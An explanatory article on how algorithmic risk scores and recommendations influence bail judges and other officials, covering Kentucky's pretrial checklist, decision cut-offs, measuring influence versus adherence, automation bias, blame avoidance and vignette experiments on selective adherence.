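# How Recommendation Systems Influence the Decisions of Judges and Public Officials

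## Predictions, recommendations and the official's power to refuse

A recommendation system for public decisions is a computer program or points checklist that proposes an outcome to an official, or selects the material the official sees, when the law leaves the decision to that official. Courts use such systems when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, how to sentence and whether to grant parole. Child-protection agencies use them to choose which families to investigate, and benefits offices use them to choose which claims to refuse. Most of the tools in criminal courts are simple and add up points for things like past convictions and missed court dates. Kentucky has used one since 1976. The official makes the final decision, but researchers disagree about how much the recommendation influences it. Some find that judges mostly follow their own judgment, others that the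 advice changes decisions a great deal. They disagree partly because they use the same names for different measurements.

Recommendation systems for judges and caseworkers have little in common with the "recommender systems" that online shops and video sites run. A video site ranks thousands of items for a viewer who chooses by taste and who has to sit through the film if it is dull. A judge or caseworker decides about somebody else, often between two or three options, for purposes set by statute. A court also can't count a judge's agreement with a recommendation as a success, the way a shop can count a purchase, because the judge may be agreeing with a mistake.

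Systems that only present material can also influence decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, lists case triage, information retrieval and document summaries among the legal uses of AI. None of these proposes an outcome. But *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that in research teams, whoever controls which evidence and alternatives are visible can shape a decision without having any right to approve it, and the same applies in courts. A case summary that leaves out the defendant's steady job can influence a judge in some of the ways a recommendation would, even though it doesn't look like one.

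### One bail decision at four levels

In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on charges of cocaine and marijuana possession, two traffic violations and a gun offense. Judge Megan Thornton set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail. He had not been convicted when *Justice by geography* (Musgrave and Desrochers, 2019) reported the case. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) retells it to introduce the work of Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) places decision-making on a spectrum with four levels: no algorithm, a prediction, a prediction with a recommendation, and a rule that decides by itself.

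Without an algorithm, a pretrial officer would telephone the judge within a day of booking a hypothetical defendant with charges like White's. The officer would describe the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge would decide in a few minutes.

The checklist that Kentucky used from March 2011 to mid-2013 predicted a defendant's risk without recommending a decision. It added 7 points for a new offence while another case was pending, 2 for past misdemeanour convictions, 2 for a history of drug or alcohol abuse and 1 for having no verified means of support. A defendant with all four scored 12. Scores of 6 to 13 counted as "moderate" risk, and officers told judges the risk level but not the score. A judge who was told "moderate" could still set any bail.

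A recommendation adds a proposed decision to the prediction. Under a Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011, the recommendation for every low-risk or moderate-risk defendant was release without money bail, so the judge would now hear "moderate" along with that recommendation. A judge who refused it had to give a reason, but a couple of words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. Two more points, say for an old felony conviction and a missed court date in a traffic case, would bring our defendant to 14 and into the high-risk band, for which the law set no recommendation.

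Kentucky also has a rule that decides some cases in place of a judge. Kentucky Courts' *Criminal Cases with First Bond Set CY 2017-2021* describes an Administrative Release programme that frees low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without a bond hearing, unless an exclusion applies, such as a charge that raises public safety concerns or an earlier failure to appear. From November 2015 each judge could choose whether to use the programme, and it later became mandatory. The rule is never used to detain anyone. Defendants who fall outside the release schedules go before a judge, and an order from Kentucky Courts requires pretrial staff to give that judge the risk assessment and recommendations, which are advisory.

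### The same risk, two recommendations

A prediction estimates what will happen. A recommendation proposes what to do about it, and to get from one to the other somebody has to pick a cut-off. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, derive the cut-off from the costs of two mistakes. Write *a* for the cost of detaining a person who would have caused no trouble, and *b* for the cost of releasing a person who then misses court or commits a crime. If the chance of trouble is *p*, release has an expected cost of *p × b* and detention an expected cost of *(1 − p) × a*. The two are equal at

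*p\* = a / (a + b)*

and an official who wants the lowest expected cost releases everyone at or below *p\** and detains everyone above it.

Two counties can accept the same prediction, that a defendant has a 25% risk of missing a hearing or committing a new crime, and still get different recommendations. If one county considers a bad release twice as harmful as a needless detention, its cut-off for detention is about 33%, so its system recommends "release". If the other considers a bad release four times as harmful, its cut-off is 20%, so its system recommends "detain". Data on past defendants cannot determine this ratio, which is a judgement about how much a needless month in jail matters compared with a missed hearing or a new crime.

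In Kentucky the state legislature made that judgement. About 90% of cases scored below 14 and so fell under the new recommendation to set no money bail, though judges had been doing this in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that, with the same questions and points, a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing and a cut-off of 2 would have pushed them to be harsher.

Elsewhere, each jurisdiction decides what a risk score should lead to. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 American counties use, scores a defendant's risk of failing to appear and risk of new criminal activity, both from 1 to 6, with a separate flag for violence. It does not itself recommend release or detention. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, wants each jurisdiction to write its own grid matching scores to release conditions.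 APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* suggests that the committee writing the grid include judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, jail and pretrial staff, and victim services. When a jurisdiction first adopts the PSA, it does not know how often local defendants with a given score succeed on release, so the committee may have to use success rates from the places where researchers developed the tool.

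Two of the resulting grids differ widely in how they treat a defendant with the top score on both scales. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* lists "Detention Hearing", with maximum supervision if the judge releases him anyway. *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department in California, lists release with telephone check-ins, a monthly office visit and any conditions specific to the case. It also gives defendants with those scores in Calaveras a 65% likelihood of appearing in court and a 47% likelihood of staying free of arrest. The contrast is slightly smaller than it looks, because the Calaveras grid has the form described in APPR's guide, which leaves out detention on the ground that the grid applies only after a judge has decided to release. But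 local officials chose whether their grid would suggest detention.

Prediction and recommendation are harder to separate in a courtroom than in theory. A tool that reports "high risk" has already put a probability into a category, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that statistics alone cannot determine whether a 20% or 35% chance of reoffending counts as high. A judge may well take "high risk" as advice to detain. McLaughlin and Spiess's model allows for officials to read a recommendation into a score alone. It is still useful to reserve the word "recommendation" for systems that propose an action, because otherwise one cannot ask what the proposal added to the score.

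### Nominal and effective discretion

Nominal discretion is an official's formal power to decide differently from what the system proposes. Effective discretion is the practical ability to use that power, given the official's time, information, incentives and supervision. In economics, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) makes a similar distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the effective control over decisions. In the paper's theory, real authority depends on who has the information, and overload and urgency are among the conditions that affect how much of it subordinates hold.

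A bail judge who has a few minutes per case and listens by telephone to facts that somebody else collected fits that description fairly well. The judge has the right to decide, but the officer who fills in the checklist and the people who wrote it may have a good share of the control. This is an analogy, since Aghion and Tirole wrote about superiors and subordinates, and a checklist, unlike a subordinate, has no career interests.

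Kentucky shows how the two kinds of discretion can differ. A judge could override the recommendation, meaning depart from it, by saying a few words. Although this formal requirement was minimal, Albright found that the recommendation changed many decisions. Refusing can carry risks outside the procedure, for instance for a judge who releases someone against advice and then reads about a new crime. Officials may also still override recommendations when they have to fill in a demanding form, so the form does not by itself prove that they have lost their independence. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* offers a more useful check than the wording of the rule. Approval has substance only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it to someone more senior. Legal tests of human involvement use similar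 criteria.

### Why agreement does not measure influence

The easiest number to collect is the adherence rate, the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation, for whatever reason. It doesn't measure influence, which is the difference between the decision an official made with the recommendation and the one the same official would have made without it. Suppose officials agree with a system in 90 of 100 cases, an adherence rate of 90%. If they would have made the recommended decision in 88 cases without the system, it changed at least 2 decisions. If they would have done so in only 60, it changed at least 30.

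*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) defines three "potential decisions" for each case: what the official would do if the system recommended yes, if it recommended no, and if it made no recommendation. These combine into four types of response. The official may ignore the system and decide the same way regardless, comply with whichever answer it recommends, defy it by doing the opposite, or make the same decision after either recommendation but a different one without any. The same judge can respond in different ways in different cases.

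An official who ignores the system will still often match its recommendations by coincidence, and one who complies may already have held the same view. Comparing the number of matches with and without the system can also understate its influence, because a decision that moves away from the advice cancels one that moves toward it. If 90 decisions match the recommendations with the system and 88 match without it, perhaps 2 decisions moved toward the advice and none moved away. But 12 could have moved toward it and 10 away, in which case the system changed 22 outcomes. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that recommendations never push people in the opposite direction, which makes the lower figure exact. They defend this assumption about people's behavior as the ordinary case, since defiance makes sense mainly when a system is badly designed or the official's incentives are perverse.

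A judge cannot decide the same case both with and without advice, so researchers compare groups of cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied Dane County, Wisconsin, where a formula turns PSA scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond (release on a promise to return, with no deposit). They computed the recommendation for every case and randomly chose whether the judge saw it. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of the 943 cases where the judge did not. The evidence of influence is the difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), not the 75.5% alone, because the judge often made the recommended decision without seeing the recommendation.

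Totals from the same table show that the judge imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the recommendation and in 25.6% with it. The agreement figures suggest that the tool moved some decisions toward cash bail and about as many away from it, so an observer who tracked only the overall rate would have concluded that the tool did nothing.

Override rates mislead in the same way, because they are 100% minus the adherence rate. If judges would have detained 70 of 100 people without advice, but detain only 40 when the system recommends releasing all 100, they override it 40% of the time even though it has changed at least 30 decisions.

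### The outcome nobody sees

Researchers can measure influence by comparing decisions, but to judge whether it improved them, they also need outcomes, which are missing when an official refuses someone. Needless refusals therefore go undetected, while lenient mistakes come to light and can be traced to a named person. Keith White was in jail for 83 days, so nobody can learn whether he would have come to court from home. If the judge had released him and he had disappeared, the mistake would have been known. McKay notes the same problem in lending, where a bank sees which loans go unpaid but never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

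Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it affects the tools as well as the judges. Earlier bail decisions hide the outcomes that risk assessments are supposed to predict, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain why it can fail to give each detained defendant the reoffending rate of released defendants with the same score. Judges also act on things that the data do not record, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, so a detained defendant and a released one with the same score may differ in whatever led to the detention. According to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), all the other methods of filling in the missing outcomes rest on assumptions that nobody can verify.

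Randomly choosing which cases come with a recommendation gets around part of the difficulty. A judge errs by releasing a defendant who then misbehaves, or by imposing bail on one who would have behaved well if released. The court can observe only the first kind of error. The number of needless bail decisions equals the number of defendants who would have behaved well if released, minus the number who were released and did behave well. The first of these numbers is unknown, but randomisation makes those defendants' share of cases the same with and without a recommendation, apart from sampling error, so it cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore compare a judge's errors with and without advice while assuming nothing about how the people who did not go free would have behaved. The method gives only the difference in error rates,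 so how often the judge imposes bail needlessly in either group remains unknown.

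## Why a proposed answer might change a decision

A randomised trial like the one in Dane County can show that a recommendation changed a judge's decisions, but it can't show why. The reason matters to anyone who wants to fix a bad result. A more accurate tool should help if a judge releases more people because of what she learned about them from the tool, but it may change nothing if she releases them because the recommendation gives her an excuse. Several explanations are plausible, and more than one can be true of the same judge.

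### New information

The simplest explanation is that the judge learns something new from the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess give the example of a judge who hears the defendant answer questions in court, while the algorithm draws on a large database of past defendants. If the judge puts the risk of misconduct at 20% and then learns that the tool rates the defendant as high risk, she has good reason to raise her estimate, which may then be high enough for her to order detention.

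If recommendations only inform a judge's predictions, they should have no effect on a judge who already has the prediction. Kentucky's 2011 law came close to testing this, because it based recommendations on risk levels that judges could already hear. A judge who had heard "moderate" learned nothing more about the defendant from "moderate, release without money bail". Albright reasons that, on that assumption, the law should not have changed that judge's decisions.

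She might have learned, though, that the legislature wanted moderate-risk defendants to be released. A judge who defers to legislators on policy could change her decisions for that reason, without believing anything new about the defendant or fearing blame. Albright's model doesn't separate this deference from self-protection, and the two would look similar in bail records.

A judge who treats advice as information should also respond less to a tool she thinks is inaccurate. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) cites research on AI advice that found this pattern.

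### Anchors and defaults

Anchoring occurs when a number or proposal that people see first pulls their later judgement towards it. In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number could have this effect on people's estimates. If a form proposes bail of $5,000, a judge who would otherwise have set $1,000 may start at $5,000 and not come down far enough.

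Researchers often measure the pull of advice with a ratio called the weight of advice:

*weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)*

Someone who first puts a risk at 20%, sees advice of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) cites an average weight of about 0.3 in earlier research, and 0.54 among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI help.

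Giving a proposed answer a lot of weight doesn't prove anchoring, because averaging your estimate with that of an independent, well-meaning adviser is usually sensible. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate in view. In the second round, the system's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. They interpret this as moderate anchoring. But the AI help also made the experts more accurate overall, so some of that weight was probably good use of information.

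Varying when people see the advice gives a cleaner test of whether it influences them only by giving them information. A person who commits to an estimate and then sees the advice has the same information as one who sees the advice first. If the advice influences the first person less, information alone can't explain the difference. McLaughlin and Spiess cite two studies that found that people followed the advice more closely when they saw it at the start.

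A judge choosing between "release" and "detain" has no number to adjust, but a recommendation can still work as a default, the outcome that follows unless the judge intervenes. In Kentucky, judges who rejected a recommendation had to give a brief reason over the phone. Researchers could test whether this requirement mattered by keeping the recommendations the same and requiring judges to give a reason for agreeing, too.

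### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias means following a system's advice despite having evidence that the advice is wrong. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) traces it to two causes that psychologists have proposed: people think automated systems are superior, and they are reluctant to do demanding mental work. It can produce errors of commission and errors of omission (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). A judge makes an error of commission if she sets bail because the tool reports a missed court date, though her file shows that a different man with the same name missed it. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a threat to a witness because the checklist didn't flag it.

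Some writers use the term more loosely. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) applies it to any tendency to believe computers or follow their advice. The same passage mentions that officials may lack time or want to reduce their own responsibility, which are separate explanations with different remedies.

To isolate automation bias, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc propose comparing how officials respond to a program's advice and to the same advice from a human expert, when they also have evidence against it. Following the program more often would suggest that officials are influenced by its being a machine, but even if they follow both equally, they may still defer too much to advisers in general. Rosbach and colleagues instead measured the share of cases in which an expert's correct judgement became wrong after faulty AI advice, and found it was about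 7%. This measures harm from bad advice but doesn't show whether a human adviser would have done less harm. It would also be rash to apply the figure to judges, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

Besides automation bias, which would lead officials to follow advice whoever it was about, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected selective adherence, in which officials follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They based this on research finding that public officials tend to give more weight to information that agrees with what they already believe. A caseworker who distrusts a minority group may accept a high-risk score for one of its members and question the same score for someone else. The program could make this worse because it seems neutral, which can make a prejudiced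 decision look objective. It can also act as a "moral buffer" by making officials feel that the machine is in charge.

Researchers can detect selective adherence by changing only the person's name or background and checking whether officials given the same evidence and advice follow it equally often. Uneven adherence can have causes other than prejudice. McLaughlin and Spiess cite work by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac in which judges resisted harsh recommendations for young defendants and lenient ones for older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the judges were applying a long-standing sentencing norm that treats youth as a reason for mercy.

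### Saved effort under caseload

A judge with three minutes for a case can take the recommendation instead of working through the file. She may do so because she has forty other cases that day, even if she doesn't think computers are superior.

If saved effort explains the influence of recommendations, that influence should grow with caseload and shrink when advice becomes easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research that is consistent with the second prediction. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone, although explanations can also increase over-reliance. Asking people to decide before they saw the advice also reduced over-reliance, but this can't separate saved effort from anchoring, because people who have already decided have no work left to save and also have a starting point of their own. A better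 test would show judges the advice first, then give them plenty of time and an easy way to check it. This would remove their reason for saving effort but leave the anchor in place.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. The pathology experts relied more on the AI system when time was short, and their mistakes from following it became larger, though no more frequent. Rosbach and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on automation when time was critical. A heavy caseload can also make officials less responsive to recommendations. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* describes decision-makers who respond less to certain recommendations once they reach their capacity to act on them. For example, a judge might stop acting on "release with supervision" when few places are left on a supervision programme.

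The same paper models habit. In one simple version, a judge starts responding to the tool once she has received advice in a large enough share of her past cases. If real judges behave this way, an experiment that shows advice in only half of cases could understate the influence of a tool that a court uses in every case.

### Protection from blame

A recommendation can also change how much a mistake hurts the judge. Albright assumes that judges care about their reputations, and that lenient mistakes damage them more than harsh ones. If a judge releases a defendant without money bail and he commits a crime, she looks wrong. If she sets bail and he pays it and then commits a crime, her harshness looks justified. If he can't pay and stays in jail, as Keith White did, nobody can show that jailing him was needless.

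In simplified form, the judge in Albright's model sets money bail when

*p × c > d*

where *p* is the risk of misconduct, *c* is the cost to the judge of a visible mistake and *d* is the cost to her of detaining someone. Take a defendant with *p* = 0.25, and let *c* = 10 and *d* = 2 in arbitrary units. Releasing him has an expected cost of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, which is more than 2, so she sets bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. If he misbehaves, she can say that she followed the recommendation, and the legislature takes some of the blame. If this cuts *c* to 7, the expected cost of release falls to 1.75, which is less than 2, and she releases him. Her estimate of his risk is 25% both times.

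The judge's cut-off is *d / c*, so the recommendation raises it from 20% to about 29%. The model therefore predicts a different decision only in marginal cases, where the defendant's risk falls between those two figures. She would have released someone with a 10% risk anyway, and she still sets bail for someone with a 40% risk.

The simple version assumes that everyone who gets money bail stays in jail. Albright's full version multiplies *d* by the chance that the defendant stays in jail. If half of defendants can pay, the result is only 1 and the cut-offs fall to 10% and about 14%, so the man with a 25% risk gets bail with or without the recommendation. It is a little unclear where *d* comes from if judges care only about reputation and nobody can prove that a detention was needless. A judge who simply dislikes jailing people would also have a *d*, and the arithmetic would be the same.

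"Detain" advice should have the opposite effect. A judge who releases someone against it is more exposed to blame than if she had received no advice. If *c* rises from 10 to 13, her cut-off drops from 20% to about 15%, and she would detain defendants who fall between the two. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man given low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained partly that the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. For "release" advice, she cites New York City judges who routinely said they were freeing people only because the law forced them to, though such a law protects a judge from blame better than advice does.

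A judge risks little by refusing "release" advice, because nobody will see the mistake if the defendant would have behaved. If she refuses "detain" advice, she could lose the next election. We should therefore expect judges to override "release" more readily than "detain". But "detain" advice doesn't necessarily change more decisions. In the example, taking 3 off *c* moved the cut-off by almost 9 percentage points, while adding 3 moved it by less than 5, and the number of decisions changed also depends on how many defendants fall within each range.

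If recommendations influence judges by giving them public cover, that influence should depend on who knows about the advice. A confidential recommendation could still inform a judge, anchor the decision or save time, but it would provide little public cover. Kentucky's recommendations were not confidential, so Albright's finding that they changed decisions could reflect public cover, but it could also reflect a default effect, saved effort or deference to the legislature. The finding does count against the idea that advice works only through new information.

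There is some doubt about whether blame shifts. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) gives reasons to expect that it does, including that an AI system's opacity makes responsibility hard to assign and that people who want to avoid responsibility can take advantage of this. But Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested worries about blame and over-reliance in two survey experiments about courts, using three representative American samples, and found no support for their hypotheses. Judges could still act on a fear of blame, even if the public would not blame them as they expect.

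People's own sense of responsibility may be harder to shift than Albright's model suggests. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone while an AI system left them six, four, two or one possible actions. Those with one option felt less responsible for a crash, but those with two did not differ significantly from those with six. A judge who receives a recommendation still has at least two options. However, Albright's model is about blame from other people, and the participants did not have to answer to voters.

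### A penalty for contradicting the advice

McLaughlin and Spiess model a recommendation that changes preferences as well as beliefs. They start from the cut-off *a / (a + b)*, with *a* again the cost of a needless detention and *b* the cost of a bad release. They then add a private penalty for mistakes made against advice. If the system recommends "detain" and the judge releases someone who misbehaves, she suffers an extra cost *D*. If it recommends "release" and she needlessly detains, she suffers an extra cost *E*. Her cut-offs become

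*after "detain": a / (a + b + D)*

*after "release": (a + E) / (a + b + E)*

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the ordinary cut-off is 33%. A penalty of 1 lowers it to 25% after a "detain" recommendation or raises it to 50% after a "release" recommendation. Suppose the judge first thinks a defendant has a 20% risk, and a "detain" recommendation reasonably leads her to raise that to 30%. She would still release him on the information alone, because 30% is below 33%, but with the penalty she detains him, because 30% is above the lowered cut-off of 25%.

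The penalty could come from an audit, or from a reviewer who knows what the defendant did afterwards and disapproves of the departure. It could also come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. McLaughlin and Spiess treat the recommended action as the point from which the judge measures her losses. If she counts a loss as λ times an equal gain, the penalties are *D* = (λ − 1) × *b* and *E* = (λ − 1) × *a*.

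This model treats "release" advice differently from Albright's, which matters for Kentucky. If nobody sees needless detentions, institutional pressure makes *E* close to zero, and "release" advice then affects only what the judge believes. In Albright's model, the advice also affects the decision directly because it reduces the blame for following it, an effect that McLaughlin and Spiess's equations leave out. Loss aversion could also give "release" advice a direct effect, since the judge may feel a needless detention as a loss even if nobody else notices it.

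In the model, larger penalties make judges follow advice more and make decisions worse on average, because judges stop acting on what only they know. The damage is greatest in hard cases, because a judge who is certain how a defendant will behave has no mistake to fear and can ignore the penalty. In some settings, any recommendation leads to worse decisions than no recommendation. This could not happen without the penalty if judges interpreted the advice correctly.

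These results depend on the judge and the tool's designer agreeing on *a* and *b*. Kentucky passed its law after a large rise in the number of people incarcerated, and its legislature and judges may well have disagreed about how bad a needless detention is. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that in such a case the extra pressure to follow advice might improve decisions from the designer's point of view. Whether judges follow the advice too much then depends on whether one uses the designer's values or the judges'.

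### When to withhold advice

If judges are afraid to contradict "detain", the model implies that the tool should recommend it less often. In McLaughlin and Spiess's example, a judge and a tool each hold one piece of evidence about a defendant, scored from 0 to 1. The defendant will misbehave if the two scores add up to 1 or more. With *b* twice *a*, a tool that decided alone would detain whenever its score was above 1/3. If it instead advises a judge who faces no penalty for contradicting "detain", it should recommend detention only when its score is above 1/2, because she will weigh the two mistakes herself. If she does face a penalty, the threshold should be higher still.

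The designer can also let the tool make no recommendation for scores in the middle. In the same example without a penalty, the best design does this for the middle third of scores. This helps even a fearless judge, because she learns that the case is close, but it helps a fearful judge more, because she can use her own knowledge without going against a recommendation. With this option, some design will always do at least as well as the judge or the tool alone, provided that the judge faces no penalty when the tool makes no recommendation.

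Scores can cause the same trouble if the judge reads a high one as advice to detain. McLaughlin and Spiess show that hiding scores in the middle range can improve decisions, even though it gives the judge less information. If the judge already sees the full score and shares the designer's view of the costs, adding an explicit recommendation can only distort her choice.

Withholding recommendations in close cases works only if officials don't take a missing recommendation as favoring either decision. A Kentucky judge who received no recommendation could infer that the defendant was high risk, so officials would need to know that a missing recommendation means the case is close.

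McLaughlin and Spiess later tested selective advice in an online experiment where people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The best algorithm assumed that people would take advice only when uncertain, and aimed its recommendations at those cases. People who used it did better than people without help and better than the best algorithm alone. This supports aiming advice at uncertain cases, though we can't learn much about fear of blame from a hypothetical hiring task.

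### Why experts might ignore the advice

There are also reasons to expect recommendations to have little effect. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) defines "algorithm aversion" as a preference for human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better. It lists a desire for agency as one cause. A judge may think that deciding is her job and should not be left to a points checklist. She may also have good reason to depart from the tool's recommendation, because she has heard things in court that the tool cannot record.

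People also tend to stop responding to an alert after many false alarms. But a judge mostly sees the tool's lenient mistakes, because needless detentions stay hidden. She could therefore come to distrust "release" more than "detain", even if the tool is wrong equally often about both. Fear of blame would produce the same lopsided pattern of overrides, so the pattern alone can't show which explanation is right. If distrust is the cause, overrides should become more common after the judge sees the tool fail, and they should occur even when nobody else will know what the tool recommended.

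Expertise seems to strengthen resistance to recommendations. Among the pathologists, those with more professional experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI system. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found people under-rely on AI more often than they over-rely on it, though this depends heavily on context. McLaughlin and Spiess's later paper cites another review, of 53 articles that compared people alone, algorithms alone and people with algorithmic help. People with help did best in only 16. This result doesn't show whether people rely on algorithms too little or too much, because they can lose accuracy by ignoring good advice or by following bad advice.

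A judge can distrust a tool and still let it change her decisions. In the bail example, she could dismiss the checklist as worthless and keep her own estimate of 25%, but she would release the defendant once the recommendation reduced the penalty she faces for a visible mistake from 10 to 7. Asking judges whether they trust a tool is therefore a poor way to find out how much it influences them.

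## Experiments with invented cases

Researchers can test some of these explanations with vignette experiments, in which participants read short descriptions of people and decide what should happen to them. The researchers randomly choose who receives advice, or what kind, and keep everything else the same. In an online survey, they can tell half the participants that a score came from a computer and the other half that it came from a consultant, which would be hard to do with judges in a real court. Some researchers make the cases up and others cut real ones down to a few lines, but in both designs the participant's answer has no effect on the person described.

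### The same score from a machine and from an expert

In three Dutch surveys, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared how people responded to a program's advice and to the same advice from human experts. Participants acted as board members of a secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. They read a human resources officer's short evaluation of each teacher, one positive, one mixed and one negative, and saw a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well each teacher would perform. The scores were 4, 6 and 8, and everyone read that the scoring method was 95% accurate. Half the participants, chosen at random, read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, while the rest read that consultants had.

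The researchers made the two kinds of evidence conflict by never giving the negative evaluation to the teacher who scored 4. A participant who followed the score therefore had to let go of a teacher whom the officer had rated above a colleague. Ordinary citizens are more realistic participants here than in a bail experiment, because Dutch school boards can include parents and other volunteers.

In the table, "followed" means that the participant let the lowest-scoring teacher go. The last two columns cover only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in study 2 and 1,203 in study 3.

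| Study | Participants | Followed algorithm | Followed consultants | Followed, low scorer has Dutch name | Followed, low scorer has Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | not tested | not tested |
| 2, March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 3, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

If people deferred to the algorithm because it was a machine, they should have followed it more often than they followed the consultants. In the first two studies combined, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the consultants, a difference that chance could easily produce. About 80% in each group let go of the teacher with the negative evaluation. The combined sample would probably have revealed a gap of about 5 percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller one. The civil servants followed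 the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants.

These results count against automation bias, but they don't show how much the scores influenced anyone. No group saw the written evaluations alone, so we don't know whom people would have dismissed without the scores. In the first two studies, between 7% and 11% of participants dismissed the teacher who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Some of those who picked the low scorer may have paid just as little attention to the score, in which case fewer than 11% deferred to it. But every participant had a plainly negative evaluation to rely on, and a score that rarely outweighs one might still decide a closer choice.

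Other experiments have found more trust in algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their tasks included estimating a number from an image and making forecasts. The difference from the Dutch results may be partly because someone guessing a number from an image may have little other information, while the Dutch participants had an evaluation from an officer who presumably knew the teachers.

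Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest another reason they did not find the automation bias that psychologists have documented in aviation and healthcare. People in those fields routinely use reliable automation, but only 21% of the citizens who received algorithmic advice said they were familiar with public bodies using algorithms. If familiarity explains the difference, officials could become more deferential after years of using a tool that usually works.

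### Changing the teacher's name

In study 2, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence. For about half the participants, they changed the low scorer's typical Dutch surname to El Amrani, which is common among Dutch citizens with a Moroccan background. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% (about 47 people) let her go when she had the Moroccan name, compared with 8.6% (about 35 people) when she had the Dutch one.

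This is fairly weak evidence. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the expected direction about 4% of the time, and in either direction about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. The researchers registered their prediction in advance, which is an argument for counting only the expected direction. When they excluded people who had not read the task properly, the figures were 9.5% and 7%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant, though the sample was also smaller.

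The gap between the two teachers came mostly from participants who thought human consultants had produced the scores. Of these, 12.9% let go of the teacher with the Moroccan name and 6.2% the teacher with the Dutch name. Among participants who thought an algorithm had produced the scores, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected the algorithm to make selective adherence worse, but found no sign of this. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.147), so it doesn't show that algorithms reduce prejudice.

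Lay participants in American bail experiments also followed a risk assessment more closely when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one, according to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's summary of two 2019 papers by Ben Green and Yiling Chen. The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show whether participants would have treated a probation officer's estimate the same way.

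The civil servants in study 3 did the opposite of the citizens. They let the low scorer go 5.0% of the time when she had the Moroccan name, compared with 8.3% when she did not. A gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the civil servants were reacting to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to flag families for checks. The government had resigned over the scandal a few weeks before the survey.

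Some evidence supports the part of this explanation that concerns distrust of algorithms. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public organisations used algorithms, 6.9% of those advised by the algorithm followed it and 8.8% of those advised by consultants followed them, which is not a significant difference. If about half of those 498 received each kind of advice, the figures for the remaining civil servants were roughly 4% for the algorithm and 8% or 9% for the consultants. So those who knew about government algorithms were less willing than the others to follow the algorithm and about as willing to follow consultants, as we would expect if the scandal had put people off algorithms. But fewer than 20 people in each group followed the algorithm, and people who know about government algorithms may distrust them for other reasons.

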